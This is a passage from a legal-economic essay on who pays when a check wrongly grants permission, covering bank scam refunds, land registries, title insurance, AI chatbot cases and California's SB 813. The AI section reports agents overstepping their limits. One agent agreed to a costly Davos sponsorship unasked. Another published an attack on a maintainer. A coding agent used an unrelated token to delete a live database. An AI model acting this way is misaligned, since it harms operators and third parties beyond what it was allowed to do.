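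So far, the British data give little support to this fear. Banks have refused about 3 per cent of claims because the customer didn't take enough care, and 0.5 per cent by value because the customer had invented the scam. Frontier Economics found no evidence that customers had become less cautious, and the PSR saw no evidence of "significant moral hazard", according to A&O Shearman's *UK PSR independent review of APP reimbursement policy* (2026). Losses fell, so if customers did become less careful, the banks' new controls more than made up for it.

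A refund also doesn't undo all the harm. In a survey for the PSR, 85 per cent of victims described long-term effects, and scams often leave people ashamed and less able to trust others. Most people would rather avoid that, even if they expect a refund.

But these figures are a weak test of moral hazard. Banks can refuse only the claims where they can prove carelessness or fraud, and they told the evaluators that the standard of caution was hard to apply even when they thought a customer had been careless. A few also suspected that more claims were invented than they could reject. More importantly, only 24 per cent of consumers knew about the rule in January 2025, and people can't become careless because of a protection they have never heard of. A better test would compare customers who know about the refunds with similar customers who don't, or customers of banks that charge the excess with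 customers of banks that waive it.

The evidence of moral hazard is stronger for the banks. Before the rule, the firms with the most incoming fraud received 25 to 40 times as much, relative to their payments, as the firms with the least. They usually owed victims nothing. Once the rule made them pay half, they cut that fraud sharply. Refunds may make some customers less careful, but that has to be weighed against the extra care they prompt from banks, which can see patterns across thousands of accounts.

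Firms that run AI agents would probably respond to protection more like the banks than the customers. Most British consumers didn't know about their refund right, but a firm would know what its contract or insurance covered and could relax its agents' precautions immediately. The reassuring evidence about consumers is therefore a poor reason to give operators full cover without a substantial deductible.

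## Land registers that compensate for their own mistakes

A land register confirms that a name belongs to a house, much as a bank's name check confirms that a name belongs to an account number. In England and Wales, the state guarantees that the register is correct. HM Land Registry, the government department that keeps it, compensates people who lose money through the department's mistakes, even if it was careful. In the year to March 2026, this cost less than half a per cent of the fees it collected. A single lawsuit emptied a former California fund that had the same purpose.

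### Who keeps the house and who gets the money

Ruth owns a house worth £400,000 and works abroad. An impostor with a forged passport offers it for sale in her name. Daniel wants to buy it, and his conveyancer (the lawyer or other specialist who handles a property sale) checks the register, which correctly lists Ruth as the owner but doesn't show whether the seller is Ruth. Daniel pays, and the impostor disappears with the money. The registry gives a false permission when it accepts the forged transfer and records Daniel as the owner.

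A forged deed normally transfers nothing, but in England registration itself makes Daniel the legal owner. Ruth discovers the fraud two years later, when the house is worth £440,000. She and Daniel are both innocent, and both want the house.

The registry, or a judge if Ruth and Daniel disagree, first decides whether to put Ruth's name back. She normally gets the house back if Daniel isn't in possession of it. If he lives there, she can get it back without his consent only if his fraud or lack of care substantially contributed to the mistake, or if leaving him as owner would be unjust. That last test gives judges a lot of discretion, and the outcome is even harder to predict if Daniel has already sold the house to someone else. The law firm Forsters notes that it is unclear whether the original owner should get the land and the latest buyer the money, or the other way round.

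Whoever loses a house because of a mistake in the land register can claim compensation under Schedule 8 of the *Land Registration Act 2002*. The schedule covers loss caused by correcting the register, or by a mistake whose correction would have taken land from someone else. It also covers mistakes in official searches and copies. If an honest owner relied on a forged deed, the registry can't refuse their claim on the ground that the deed never gave them anything to lose, because the Act treats them as having suffered a loss.

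| What happened | Who keeps the house | What the registry pays |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel was careful and lives there, and the register stays as it is | Daniel | Up to £400,000 to Ruth |
| Daniel was careful but hadn't moved in, and Ruth's name goes back | Ruth | Up to £440,000 to Daniel |
| Ruth's name goes back, and Daniel was a quarter responsible for his loss | Ruth | Up to £330,000 to Daniel |
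| Daniel's carelessness caused his whole loss | Ruth | Nothing |
| Daniel helped the impostor | Ruth | Nothing |

The first two amounts differ because the Act values the house at the time of the mistake if the register isn't corrected, and just before the correction if it is. Ruth may receive interest, but if prices have risen quickly she still won't be able to buy a similar house.

This arrangement treats two innocent people better than the surveillance immunity did, because the one who loses the property can still claim compensation.

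### When the claimant was careless

Under the *Land Registration Act 2002*, a claimant who took any part in the fraud gets nothing, but carelessness reduces the payment in proportion to the claimant's share of the responsibility. If Daniel gave the house to his daughter, his carelessness would count against her claim, but it wouldn't if she had bought the house from him and registered the purchase.

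By contrast, a taxpayer who leaves a relevant fact out of a ruling request loses all protection. The proportional rule is fairer to someone who made a small mistake, but it can lead to arguments about whether the right share is 10 or 30 per cent.

Courts have not treated trust in the registry as carelessness. In *Swift 1st Ltd v The Chief Land Registrar* (Patten, 2015), the Court of Appeal held that a lender was entitled to compensation after it registered a mortgage that turned out to be a forgery and lost it when the registry corrected the register. According to the property magazine Estates Gazette, the agreed loss was £90,658.99, and the trial judge made no deduction because there was no evidence that the lender had been careless. In *Prestige Properties* (2002), a judge held that the agent who had obtained an official certificate could not be liable for losses from errors in it.

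A guarantee would be worth little if people had to double-check it. Letting people rely on it without checking is easier to accept for a register than for a classifier, because the register gives everyone the same answer about the same house, so nobody can get a better answer by leaving something out. Deception is possible only when somebody applies to change the register, whereas an AI agent supplies the facts itself every time it asks for permission.

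### What the guarantee costs

HM Land Registry's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025-26* (2026) records payments of £2,441,709 on 775 claims, up from £1,623,932 on 745 claims the year before. The registry collected £496.8 million in fees in 2025-26, so it paid out about 49 pence on claims for every £100 it collected. That is 53 pence for each of the year's 4.6 million applications to change the register.

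Five of the 775 claims involved fraud or forgery, but they accounted for 38 per cent of the money paid. They averaged about £187,000 each, compared with about £2,000 for the rest. The largest payment, £580,183, was for a forged transfer of an entire property. Three quarters of the claims concerned lost documents, administrative errors or faulty extracts from filed papers.

Fraud could soon cost the registry more. It received nine new fraud claims during the year, valued at £6 million, though it often settles claims for much less than their recorded value.

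The *Land Registration Act 2002* lets the registry recover its payment from anyone who caused or substantially contributed to the loss by fraud. The registry can also take over the claimant's right to sue, for instance against a careless conveyancer. It can rarely recover much from an impostor who has disappeared with the sale money. It recovered £112,192 in 2025-26, less than 5 per cent of what it paid out, and £399,185 the previous year.

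Prevention seems to achieve more. The registry reports that it stopped 63 fraudulent registrations in the year and helped to prevent fraudulent applications worth more than £63 million. It also offers owners a free alert when someone applies to change their property's record, and had more than 900,000 active alert accounts by March 2026. An alert could have let Ruth object before the registry recorded Daniel. A classifier's provider could rarely give such a warning, because it often won't know who might be harmed or have time to wait for an objection.

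The registry typically sends applicants about 800,000 requests a year for missing or corrected information, at an estimated cost to the property sector of £17 million, seven times what the registry paid in compensation. Many of the applications do contain errors, so these requests aren't wrongful refusals, but they show how much a provider's careful checking can cost people who have done nothing dishonest.

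### Making conveyancers check who the seller is

The conveyancer acting for the impostor who poses as Ruth has the best chance of exposing the fraud. But if that conveyancer misses it, the registry pays and passes the cost on to everyone through its fees. Under existing law, the registry may be able to sue a conveyancer who carelessly made a false statement, but Legal Futures' *Law Commission considers incentivising conveyancers detect fraud imposing new duties* notes that not every case involves such a statement.

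The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, proposed a more direct approach in 2018. Its report *Updating the Land Registration Act 2002* recommended that the registry specify the reasonable steps a conveyancer must take to verify a client's identity. A conveyancer who took those steps would owe nothing even if a fraud succeeded, while one who didn't would have to reimburse the registry for the compensation it paid, according to Mondaq's *Land registration more changes on the horizon for secured lenders*. Legal Futures' *Conveyancers face statutory duty to check identities* explains that the commission rejected a general duty of care because property lawyers persuaded it that they wouldn't know what such a duty required.

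This combines a reliance defence for the conveyancer with a fund for the victim. Ruth or Daniel could claim from the registry without waiting for a decision on whether the conveyancer had done the checks. State compensation needn't make professionals careless, as long as the state can recover the money from any who skipped a required precaution.

The weakness is that a conveyancer has no financial reason to do more than the list requires, and a fraudster can study the list, so the registry would have to keep it up to date. The same design could work for AI agents if the provider listed the facts an agent must disclose and the operator had to reimburse the fund for harm that followed an omission. It would work badly for harms involving facts that nobody thought to list.

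The list also shouldn't be too long. Adding a £1 check to each of the 4.6 million applications would cost five times what the registry paid for fraud in 2025-26. Closer checks make more sense for a house like Ruth's, which stands empty while its owner is abroad. This comparison doesn't show that existing checks are a waste, because without them the registry would pay for far more fraud.

### Private title insurance in the United States

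Most American counties keep copies of deeds but don't guarantee who owns the land. The buyer or the mortgage lender pays a single premium to a private title insurer, which arranges a search of the records and covers losses from defects that the search missed. If an impostor sold Ruth's house to Daniel there, she would normally keep it, because a forged deed transfers nothing. The insurer would cover Daniel's loss up to the limit of his policy. If he had no policy, he would have to find the impostor to get his money back.

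Insurers spend very little of the premium on losses and on handling claims. This share, called the loss ratio, was 4.3 per cent across the industry in 2025, compared with 5.2 per cent in 2024 and 2.3 per cent in 2021, according to *Industry Snapshots* (2026) from NAIC, the association of state insurance regulators. Expenses came to 98.5 per cent of premiums, but insurers still made a profit because they have other income.

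Title insurers took in $18.5 billion in premiums in 2025 and paid just over $667 million in claims, according to MBA NewsLink's *Title Insurance Premium Volume Grows 14%*. In the first quarter of 2026, they took in $4.5 billion and paid nearly $151 million, or about 3.4 per cent of premiums, according to the industry's trade association, ALTA (2026).

AM Best's *US Title Insurers Cautiously Optimistic Despite Current Headwinds* attributes title insurers' high expenses to searching and examining records, preventing losses and paying staff. Agents who sell the policies also keep a large part of the premium. A low loss ratio may mean that searches find defects before the sale, so they don't become claims. It may also mean that customers pay too much. In Texas, where the state sets the price, losses were 1.8 per cent of premiums between 2020 and 2024, and expenses were 72.8 per cent. The Texas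 Department of Insurance calculated that rates could fall by 14.9 per cent, even after allowing for catastrophes and an 11.1 per cent profit.

HM Land Registry pays out an even smaller share of its income, so the low payout alone isn't a good argument against private insurance. The English fee also covers registration, which American buyers pay the county for separately. A better argument is that the English registry records the result of its checks for every later buyer, while American insurers often search much of the same history again at the next sale. An insurer can also exclude from the policy any defect it finds. The exclusion warns the buyer, but it also lets a provider limit its liability by guaranteeing less as well as by being more accurate.

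### The California fund that one judgment emptied

California tried to guarantee land titles itself. Under a system voters approved in 1914, a landowner could ask a court to establish who owned a property, and a registrar then issued a certificate. At first registration, the owner paid 0.1 per cent of the property's assessed value into a state fund, according to the State Lands Commission's *Report on Land Title Law of California* (1953).

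In 1917 a landowner called Austin used this procedure to cancel a $55,000 trust deed, a kind of mortgage, on his land. The company that held the trust deed didn't know about the case, because someone had sworn falsely that the company had received the court papers. The registrar issued a certificate that didn't mention the debt. Austin transferred the land to another man, who sold it to Thomas Gill and his wife for $31,400 in February 1918. A week later the company went to federal court to enforce the debt. The federal judges decided that Gill had known enough that he should have asked about the trust deed, and the land was sold in a forced sale in 1927.

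The Gills then sought compensation from the fund. The state argued that the federal ruling had already shown Gill to be careless, but Harden (1935) held in *Gill v. Johnson* that the facts that led Gill to lose the land didn't necessarily bar him from compensation. When the case returned to the same appeals court in 1937, Barnard reasoned in *Gill v. Johnson* that the law had encouraged buyers to trust the certificate, so a buyer who relied on it wasn't negligent. Even if Gill had checked the court papers, they would have looked regular. Barnard compared the fund to insurance and upheld an award of $48,000, the value of the land when the Gills lost it.

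That judgment exhausted the fund on 30 September 1937, according to State Lands Commission minutes from 1948. Ten years later the fund held $48.96 in cash and had a deficit of about $7,500, while some 200,000 certificates depended on it for protection.

If the assessors had valued the Gills' land at the full $31,400, its contribution to the fund would have been $31.40. Covering the $48,000 award therefore took the contributions from about 1,500 similar properties. The contribution didn't rise when the land's value did, and later owners paid nothing although the fund covered them too. In the decade after the judgment, registrars issued about 60,000 certificates, nearly all for land already in the system. A charge of $1 on each would have cleared the deficit and paid another claim as large as the Gills'.

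The fund also covered mistakes in the first certificate, which relied on a search of poor county records. The commission suggested that any new fund should cover only later mistakes, limit each claim and charge for every new certificate. Instead, the state ended the system in 1955, after voters agreed in 1954 to let the legislature amend or repeal the law. *Land Titles. Torrens Act* (1954) records the vote as 72 per cent to 28.

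The empty fund was only one of the reasons. Courts had also weakened the certificates, and a draft of the State Lands Commission report acknowledged that banks demanded title insurance even on registered land, so owners could pay for both registration and insurance. But the commission's staff thought Massachusetts ran a similar system satisfactorily, which suggests that the fault lay in California's design rather than in the idea of a state guarantee.

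### What keeps a fund solvent

England's guarantee is affordable mainly because serious losses are rare and mostly independent. A forged sale of Ruth's house doesn't make a forged sale in another town more likely, unless the same gang is behind both. If the registry expects five fraud claims a year and they arrive independently, it will get more than ten only about one year in seventy. Even ten claims, at the recent average cost per claim, would total less than £2 million.

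Each claim is also limited by the value of the land, which can be high. HM Land Registry's annual report mentions a London hotel that sold for £260 million in 2025. A forged transfer of that hotel could cost the registry more than it collects in fees in half a year, although a buyer would probably examine such a sale much more closely than Daniel's.

The English registry's income grows with its risks because buyers pay a fee at each sale, and pay more for expensive property. California charged once and then covered the land indefinitely. The English guarantee also isn't limited to a fixed fund. Until March 2026 the registry's fees went to the Treasury. The registry now keeps them to pay its running costs, but the Treasury still funds changes in the amount set aside for claims, so a bad year shouldn't leave Ruth or Daniel with a claim that can't be paid.

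Paying claims out of fees gives the registry a financial reason to be accurate, but a weak one, because claims are so small relative to its fee income. Halving them would save £1.2 million, a quarter of one per cent of that income. The registry probably works to prevent fraud more out of public duty and the need to keep buyers' trust.

Independence is the easiest of these conditions to lose. If a fault in identity-checking software let through 1,000 impostors, and each cost the recent average, claims would reach £187 million, more than a third of a year's fees. The oil-pollution funds survive large losses by capping what they pay for each spill, but then some victims aren't fully compensated. A fund for AI agents would face the risk of one fault causing many claims from the start, because many operators may share one classifier.

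## AI chatbots and agents that gave or acted on wrong permission

HM Land Registry compensates people because a statute requires it. No such statute covered Air Canada's chatbot, which gave a bereaved passenger the wrong answer about a refund, so a tribunal in British Columbia applied the ordinary law on careless statements and made the airline pay. The passenger who asked the question was also the person who lost money. The first disputes over AI agents that take actions leave it mostly unsettled whether strangers, such as the people on the retailer's customer list, can recover their losses.

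### The refund Air Canada didn't offer

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It wrongly replied that people who had "already travelled" could still apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of buying their ticket. The reply linked to an Air Canada page that ruled out applications after the trip.

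Moffatt flew from Vancouver to Toronto and back at full fare and applied for the refund on 17 November. In February 2023 an Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the two sides couldn't agree on a refund. Without a lawyer, Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Rivers (2024) thought this amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on it. If the argument had succeeded, Moffatt could have held only the chatbot responsible, and it had no money to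 pay compensation.

Rivers awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars for the difference between the full and reduced fares. Interest and the tribunal's fee brought the total to $812.02. (The itemised fares in the decision give a difference of $670.88, so slips in addition seem to have cost Moffatt $20.)

### What Moffatt had to prove

The claim was for negligent misrepresentation, which is a careless statement that causes a loss to someone who reasonably relies on it. Moffatt first had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, which it did because Moffatt was its customer. The chatbot's statement also had to be untrue or misleading, and the airline's own webpage contradicted it.

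Rivers then found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The airline pointed to the correct webpage, but it didn't explain why customers should trust that page more than the chatbot, or why they should check one part of its website against another. For the same reason, Rivers found that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot's answer.

Finally, the reliance had to cause a loss. Rivers accepted that Moffatt wouldn't have flown at the last minute for the full fare. A passenger who would have paid the full fare anyway would have had a weaker claim, because the wrong answer wouldn't have changed what they did.

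The people on the retailer's customer list would struggle to prove two of these elements. They bought nothing from the classifier's provider, so it may owe them no duty of care, just as the classification society owed none to the cargo owner in the *Nicholas H*. They also can't have relied on an answer they never saw. They would need to bring an ordinary negligence claim against either the provider or the retailer.

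If the retailer had to compensate them, it would be more like Moffatt, since it would be a paying customer that had received a wrong answer. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) likewise treats negligent misrepresentation as one of the existing rules that suit people who follow an AI system's advice. But the retailer could recover its money from the provider only if it had reasonably relied on the answer, which would be hard to argue if its agent had left out the phone numbers.

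*Moffatt* is also a modest precedent. Business Law Today notes that it isn't a court decision. Air Canada claimed that its contract terms protected it but never gave the tribunal a copy, so a company that submits its terms might do better.

### New York City's business chatbot

New York City launched a chatbot in October 2023 to answer business owners' questions about local rules. Reporters tested it the following year and found that some of its answers would lead businesses to break the law, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). The chatbot suggested that landlords could turn away tenants with Section 8 vouchers, a federal rent subsidy. It also said businesses could refuse cash, which a 2020 city law forbids, and employers could take a cut of their workers' tips.

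Unlike in the Air Canada case, the person asking stood to gain from these false permissions. If a restaurant owner followed the answer about tips, the waiters would lose the money.

The page originally carried a notice that the chatbot might "occasionally produce incorrect, harmful or biased content". After the first reports, the city told users to double-check the answers and not to treat them as legal or professional advice (THE CITY, 2024). The head of a restaurant trade group told Reuters that having to take an answer back to his lawyers "defeats the purpose" (Allen). Rivers had refused to expect an airline passenger to do that kind of double-checking.

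The city didn't promise to protect anyone who followed the chatbot's advice. A restaurant that faced a fine for refusing cash could try the defence from *Cox v. Louisiana*, that officials had misled it, but the notice would make relying on the chatbot look unreasonable. The waiters would be in a better position, because a chatbot can't change the law on tips and they could still claim the money from their employer. They had never agreed to the notice, but that would hardly help them sue the city, since they hadn't relied on the chatbot.

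Publicity led the city to improve some of the chatbot's answers, and the city also seems to have narrowed the range of questions it would take. Mayor Eric Adams kept it online while conceding that its answers were "wrong in some areas", as Fortune (2024) reported. It stayed up for almost two more years. In January 2026 his successor, Zohran Mamdani, called it "functionally unusable" and put its cost at around half a million dollars. A member of his transition team had read the reporting and suggested closing the chatbot to save money, and the city had taken it down by 4 February.

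A correction by the city would have reached every user at once. In the notice, the city instead asked thousands of businesses to check the same rules separately, and those that gained from a wrong answer had the least reason to check.

### Who acts when an agent shops

Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser called Comet with an assistant that can shop for its user. Amazon tried to keep the assistant off its website, then sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. Shoppers had permitted the assistant to use their Amazon accounts, but Amazon hadn't. In March 2026 a district court decided that Amazon was likely to win regardless of its customers' permission, and barred the assistant from those customers' accounts, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*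 (2026).

The Ninth Circuit lifted that order on 4 August. The hacking law applies to a person who "accesses" a computer without authorisation, and the judges held that the person here was the shopper. They described the assistant as "a tool, not a person" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). They also worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary users criminally liable for using an agent. On 18 August, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, according to FindLaw. *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (MediaPost, 2026) reports that the court rejected Amazon's latest request on 10 September, which left the ruling in place.

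The result depended on how the assistant communicates. It takes screenshots of the page on the shopper's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions for the next step. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) therefore advises firms that run agents to avoid connecting directly to other companies' systems. This is sensible legal advice, but whether an agent's firm connects directly would be a poor test of who should pay for harm, because routing messages through the shopper's computer doesn't make an agent any more careful.

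The judges expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, the law of compensation for wrongs such as negligence. Cooley adds that the result might be different for an agent with more autonomy, even under the hacking laws. It also notes that the ruling concerned only a temporary order, so the case continues.

Contract claims also remain open, possibly against the shopper. A footnote in the opinion preserves Amazon's right to control access through its terms for users, which cover people who "use, allow, enable, or cause the deployment of an Agent", according to IAPP's *Amazon-Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability*. If a shopper asked the assistant whether Amazon allowed it to place orders, and the assistant wrongly said yes, the shopper would break Amazon's terms in good faith. Any claim the shopper brought against Perplexity would then resemble Moffatt's,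 since the shopper had used Perplexity's product and trusted its answer.

### Agents that went further than their operators wanted

An operator may also bear a loss because its agent treated permission for one thing as permission for another. Yao reports that Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He couldn't pay it, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend. Nobody had asked him about the sponsorship, so there was no permission check that could have stopped it.

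In another of Yao's cases, a software maintainer reported in February 2026 that an agent had published an article attacking him after he rejected its code. He was a stranger to the agent's operator, who had let it write a blog and reportedly hadn't read the post before publication. General permission to blog is weak evidence that the operator approved this article, but that is a poor reason to deny the maintainer a claim, since the operator chose to let an agent publish without review.

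Yao wants courts to use the record of exchanges between user and agent to find where the agent departed from its task. That would help in the Davos case, where the record could show that the agent never mentioned the sponsorship to Heyneman. In the maintainer's case, the record might show only that the operator had asked for very little control.

### When the operator is also the victim

PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, stored its data with a cloud provider called Railway. On 24 April 2026, its coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a test version of the system when it had a problem with its login details. The agent found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume that held the live database and its backups. According to founder Jer Crane's account in the AI Incident Database, this took nine seconds.

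PocketOS had created the token for routine work on its web domains. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, Crane wrote that the company would never have stored it there if it had known the token could also delete live data. Railway's system accepted the command without asking for confirmation. This was a kind of false permission, because the system checked that the token was valid but not that PocketOS wanted the deletion. The banks' name check has a similar gap.

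PocketOS bore the loss immediately, without a lawsuit. Its most recent usable backup was three months old, and the disruption lasted 30 hours, according to another report in the AI Incident Database. To shift any of the loss, PocketOS would have needed a claim against Railway, Cursor or Anthropic. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) explains that cyber insurance policies usually assume an intruder, so such a policy might not have covered the loss. The disruption also hurt the car rental companies, which had chosen neither the agent nor Railway.

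Railway eventually recovered the data and now lets customers undo any deletion for 48 hours, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data back*. Before the change, customers could undo deletions made by hand on Railway's website but not those made by commands sent from software. Because of this gap, at least one other customer had already lost a volume on 13 April. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee replied that the deletion was permanent, as the documentation stated.

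Having to pay for its own mistakes should give an operator reason to be careful, but that wasn't enough here. PocketOS didn't know what its token could do, while Railway did and could add a delay for all its customers. PocketOS could still have kept a recent backup elsewhere, so making Railway pay for everything would be hard to justify. If a court divided the loss between them, both would have a reason to take the precautions they controlled.

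### What contract terms can change

Heyneman, Crane and the Comet shopper each used a company's product under terms that may largely determine what the company owes them. Technology companies commonly tell customers not to rely on a product's output, cap the damages they will pay, or require customers to reimburse them for other people's claims (an indemnity).

Suppose ten people on the retailer's customer list lose $4,000 each after a false permission. The provider was careless, the retailer's agent disclosed everything, and the law lets the victims recover from either firm. The retailer pays the provider $12,000 a year. The table shows who would bear the $40,000 loss under four invented contracts, assuming courts enforce them and both firms can pay.

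| Contract | If the victims sue the retailer | If the victims sue the provider |
|---|---|---|
| No terms on liability | Provider, $40,000 | Provider, $40,000 |
| Retailer may not rely on the verdict | Retailer, $40,000 | Provider, $40,000 |
| Damages capped at one year's fees | Retailer, $28,000; provider, $12,000 | Provider, $40,000 |
| Retailer indemnifies the provider for all claims | Retailer, $40,000 | Retailer, $40,000 |

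The cap doesn't limit what the victims can recover from the provider, because they never agreed to it. It limits what the retailer can recover from the provider if the retailer pays the victims first. Three claims use up the $12,000. After that, the provider owes the retailer nothing under the contract for further false permissions. If the provider also earns a fee per approval, it then has the same reason to be lenient as the immune provider in the worked example.

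The indemnity makes the retailer pay for the whole loss, if it can, whichever firm the victims sue. An indemnity can also protect the customer, but one limited to copyright claims, for example, would not cover losses from a leaked customer list.

A contract term against relying on the classifier's verdict can weaken the retailer's claim against the provider. It can also undermine the retailer's defence against the victims that it relied on the verdict, since a firm that agreed not to trust a verdict can hardly say it had no reason to doubt it. But the term is odd for a permission classifier, which operators buy to act on its answers, so a court might reasonably give it less weight there than in the terms of a general chatbot.

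### Whether a question to an AI model stays private

A chatbot's terms can also affect who gets to read a user's questions. Bradley Heppner, an executive accused of defrauding investors of more than $150 million, learned in 2025 that he was the target of a criminal investigation. He used Anthropic's model Claude to prepare reports on how he might defend himself, though his lawyers hadn't asked him to. The FBI seized about 31 documents recording these exchanges when it arrested him, and his lawyers tried to keep prosecutors from reading them.

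In *United States v. Heppner*, Rakoff (2026) ruled that neither attorney-client privilege nor work-product protection covered Heppner's exchanges with Claude. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice. Claude isn't a lawyer, and Heppner couldn't expect confidentiality because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to collect users' inputs and Claude's outputs, train on them and disclose them to third parties, including regulators. Rakoff found the purpose of the exchanges a closer question, but noted that Claude disclaims giving legal advice. Work-product protection covers material that lawyers or their agents prepare for a case, and Heppner had acted on his own.

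The ruling is narrower than some reports suggested. Venable's *AI, Privilege, and the Heppner Ruling* (2026) warns against concluding that every use of AI in a legal matter gives up privilege, and O'Melveny's *S.D.N.Y. First-of-its-Kind Ruling* (2026) notes that Heppner used the consumer version of Claude. Rakoff suggested that Claude might have counted as a lawyer's agent if Heppner's lawyers had told him to use it.

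When a retailer's agent asks whether it may send a customer list to a freight broker, the retailer has an even weaker claim to privilege than Heppner had, because the agent is doing ordinary business and no lawyer is involved. The retailer should assume that the victims' lawyers could obtain the question and the answer in a lawsuit.

Under a reliance defence, this favours honesty. If the agent disclosed the confidential marking, the record is the retailer's best evidence. If it didn't, the victims' lawyers can compare the question with the supplier's folder and see what the agent left out. That makes discovery more likely, and in the worked example concealment becomes unprofitable once the chance of discovery exceeds one in twelve.

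But an open record may discourage the retailer from asking, because a question that mentions the marking proves the retailer knew about it, and a refusal could later count against the retailer. Shavell's argument that confidentiality matters little for advice before acting is less convincing when the question may become evidence. A large company could have its lawyers ask the model the doubtful questions and claim privilege for them, so the open record would contain mostly easy questions.

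One compromise would be to bar victims from using a refused request as evidence of fault if the operator obeyed the refusal. Suppose the classifier refuses to let the retailer's agent send the full list, so the agent sends only the number of deliveries in each region, and someone still identifies a customer. The request shouldn't count against the retailer, because making it led to a safer choice. If the retailer had sent the list anyway, the victims should be able to show the court both the request and the refusal.

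## California's audit law and insurance for AI agents

A California bill from March 2025, SB 813, would have protected AI developers from most claims for damages if a system that had passed a private safety check later hurt someone. Under the act that the governor signed in September 2026, such a check is only evidence for a court to weigh. SB 813 dealt with approvals of whole AI systems, while the retailer's classifier approves one action at a time, but both raise the question of how much legal protection an approval should give. Firms that remain liable may want insurance, and insurers are still deciding which AI losses they will cover.

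### How the legal shield disappeared

Senator Jerry McNerney's 2025 proposal would have had the state's Attorney General approve private certifiers to assess AI systems. A certificate would have been an affirmative defence to claims for personal injury or property damage, so a defendant who could show one would have won unless its misconduct was intentional.

The defence protected both the developer of a certified system and the firms that used it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) gives the example of a company that buys certified self-driving software, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the family could recover nothing from the company or the developer. The committee thought this would give firms a reason not to look for dangers, because whatever they found might later suggest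 intent.

The committee also predicted a "race to the bottom", in which certifiers competing for developers' business would lower their standards. The worst penalty a lenient certifier faced was losing its approval, and certifiers would audit their own independence. The organisation that sponsored the bill, Fathom, hoped to become a certifier.

A group of academics and civil society experts supported the bill, arguing that AI changes too quickly for traditional agencies and that independent experts could keep standards up to date while still answering to the government. That is a good reason to use outside experts, but it doesn't explain why they would stay strict with the firms that pay them. The Attorney General could have removed a certifier whose approved system caused significant harm, but only after the harm had happened, and the victims would still have had no claim.

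Opponents objected to the bill for different reasons. The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent people who sue companies, argued that courts could already take a good safety standard into account and that victims shouldn't lose their claims because of a bad one. Trade groups were more worried about impractical standards than lenient ones. The California Chamber of Commerce thought terms such as "heightened care" were too vague, and TechNet, which represents technology companies, feared that certifiers would ignore the industry's experience.

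McNerney agreed to weaken the shield before the committee approved the bill 10–0 in April 2025. The new version created a rebuttable presumption, so a court would assume the developer of a certified system had been careful until the victim produced evidence to the contrary. Firms that only used the system lost their protection.

By January 2026 the bill had also lost the presumption, and the Senate passed it by 31 votes to 7. TechNet now complained that the scheme lacked "clear incentives", according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). The complaint was reasonable, since a developer that gains no legal protection has less reason to pay for an audit.

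The final compromise came from an Assembly committee in July, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). Section 8898.4 of the act makes an audit under an approved standard "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim that an AI system caused harm. This is close to what the Consumer Attorneys had wanted. The Assembly passed the bill 67 to 6, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026).

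### What the act does about lenient auditors

The act makes a lenient audit less valuable, because a victim's lawyer can show the court how little the auditor checked. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state-approved auditor may also charge a market rate to the company it assesses, but the payment can't depend on the result. This removes the incentive to approve that the provider in the worked example gets from earning a fee per approval. But an auditor that gives a client a failing result may still lose next year's work.

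Approved auditors must report each year on their methods and funding, but they don't have to report how often the systems they audited later caused harm. Without that information, outsiders will struggle to tell an accurate auditor from a lenient one. The act also leaves open whether victims can sue a careless auditor, a question that took a long time to settle for ship surveyors and TÜV Rheinland.

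The law will take time to have an effect. California has until 1 January 2028 to publish its criteria for auditors, and no company has to hire an auditor.

### One burst pipe under both laws

The 2025 versions covered only personal injury and property damage, so they might not have applied to people on the retailer's customer list who lost money to scammers. They would more clearly have applied to damage from a burst pipe.

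Suppose a company manages holiday flats near Lake Tahoe. To save energy, its agent requests permission from a classifier to turn off the heating in an empty flat. The classifier misinterprets the weather forecast and permits it. A pipe freezes and bursts, and the water ruins $4,000 worth of furniture owned by Nina, who lives downstairs. The classifier had a certificate or an audit of the kind that each version of SB 813 recognised.

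| Version of SB 813 | The classifier's provider | The management company |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Owes Nina nothing unless its misconduct was intentional | Owes Nina nothing unless its misconduct was intentional |
| May 2025 | The court presumes it was careful until Nina shows evidence that it wasn't | No special protection |
| January 2026 | No special protection | No special protection |
| September 2026 | Can offer the audit as evidence of care | Can offer the audit as evidence of care |

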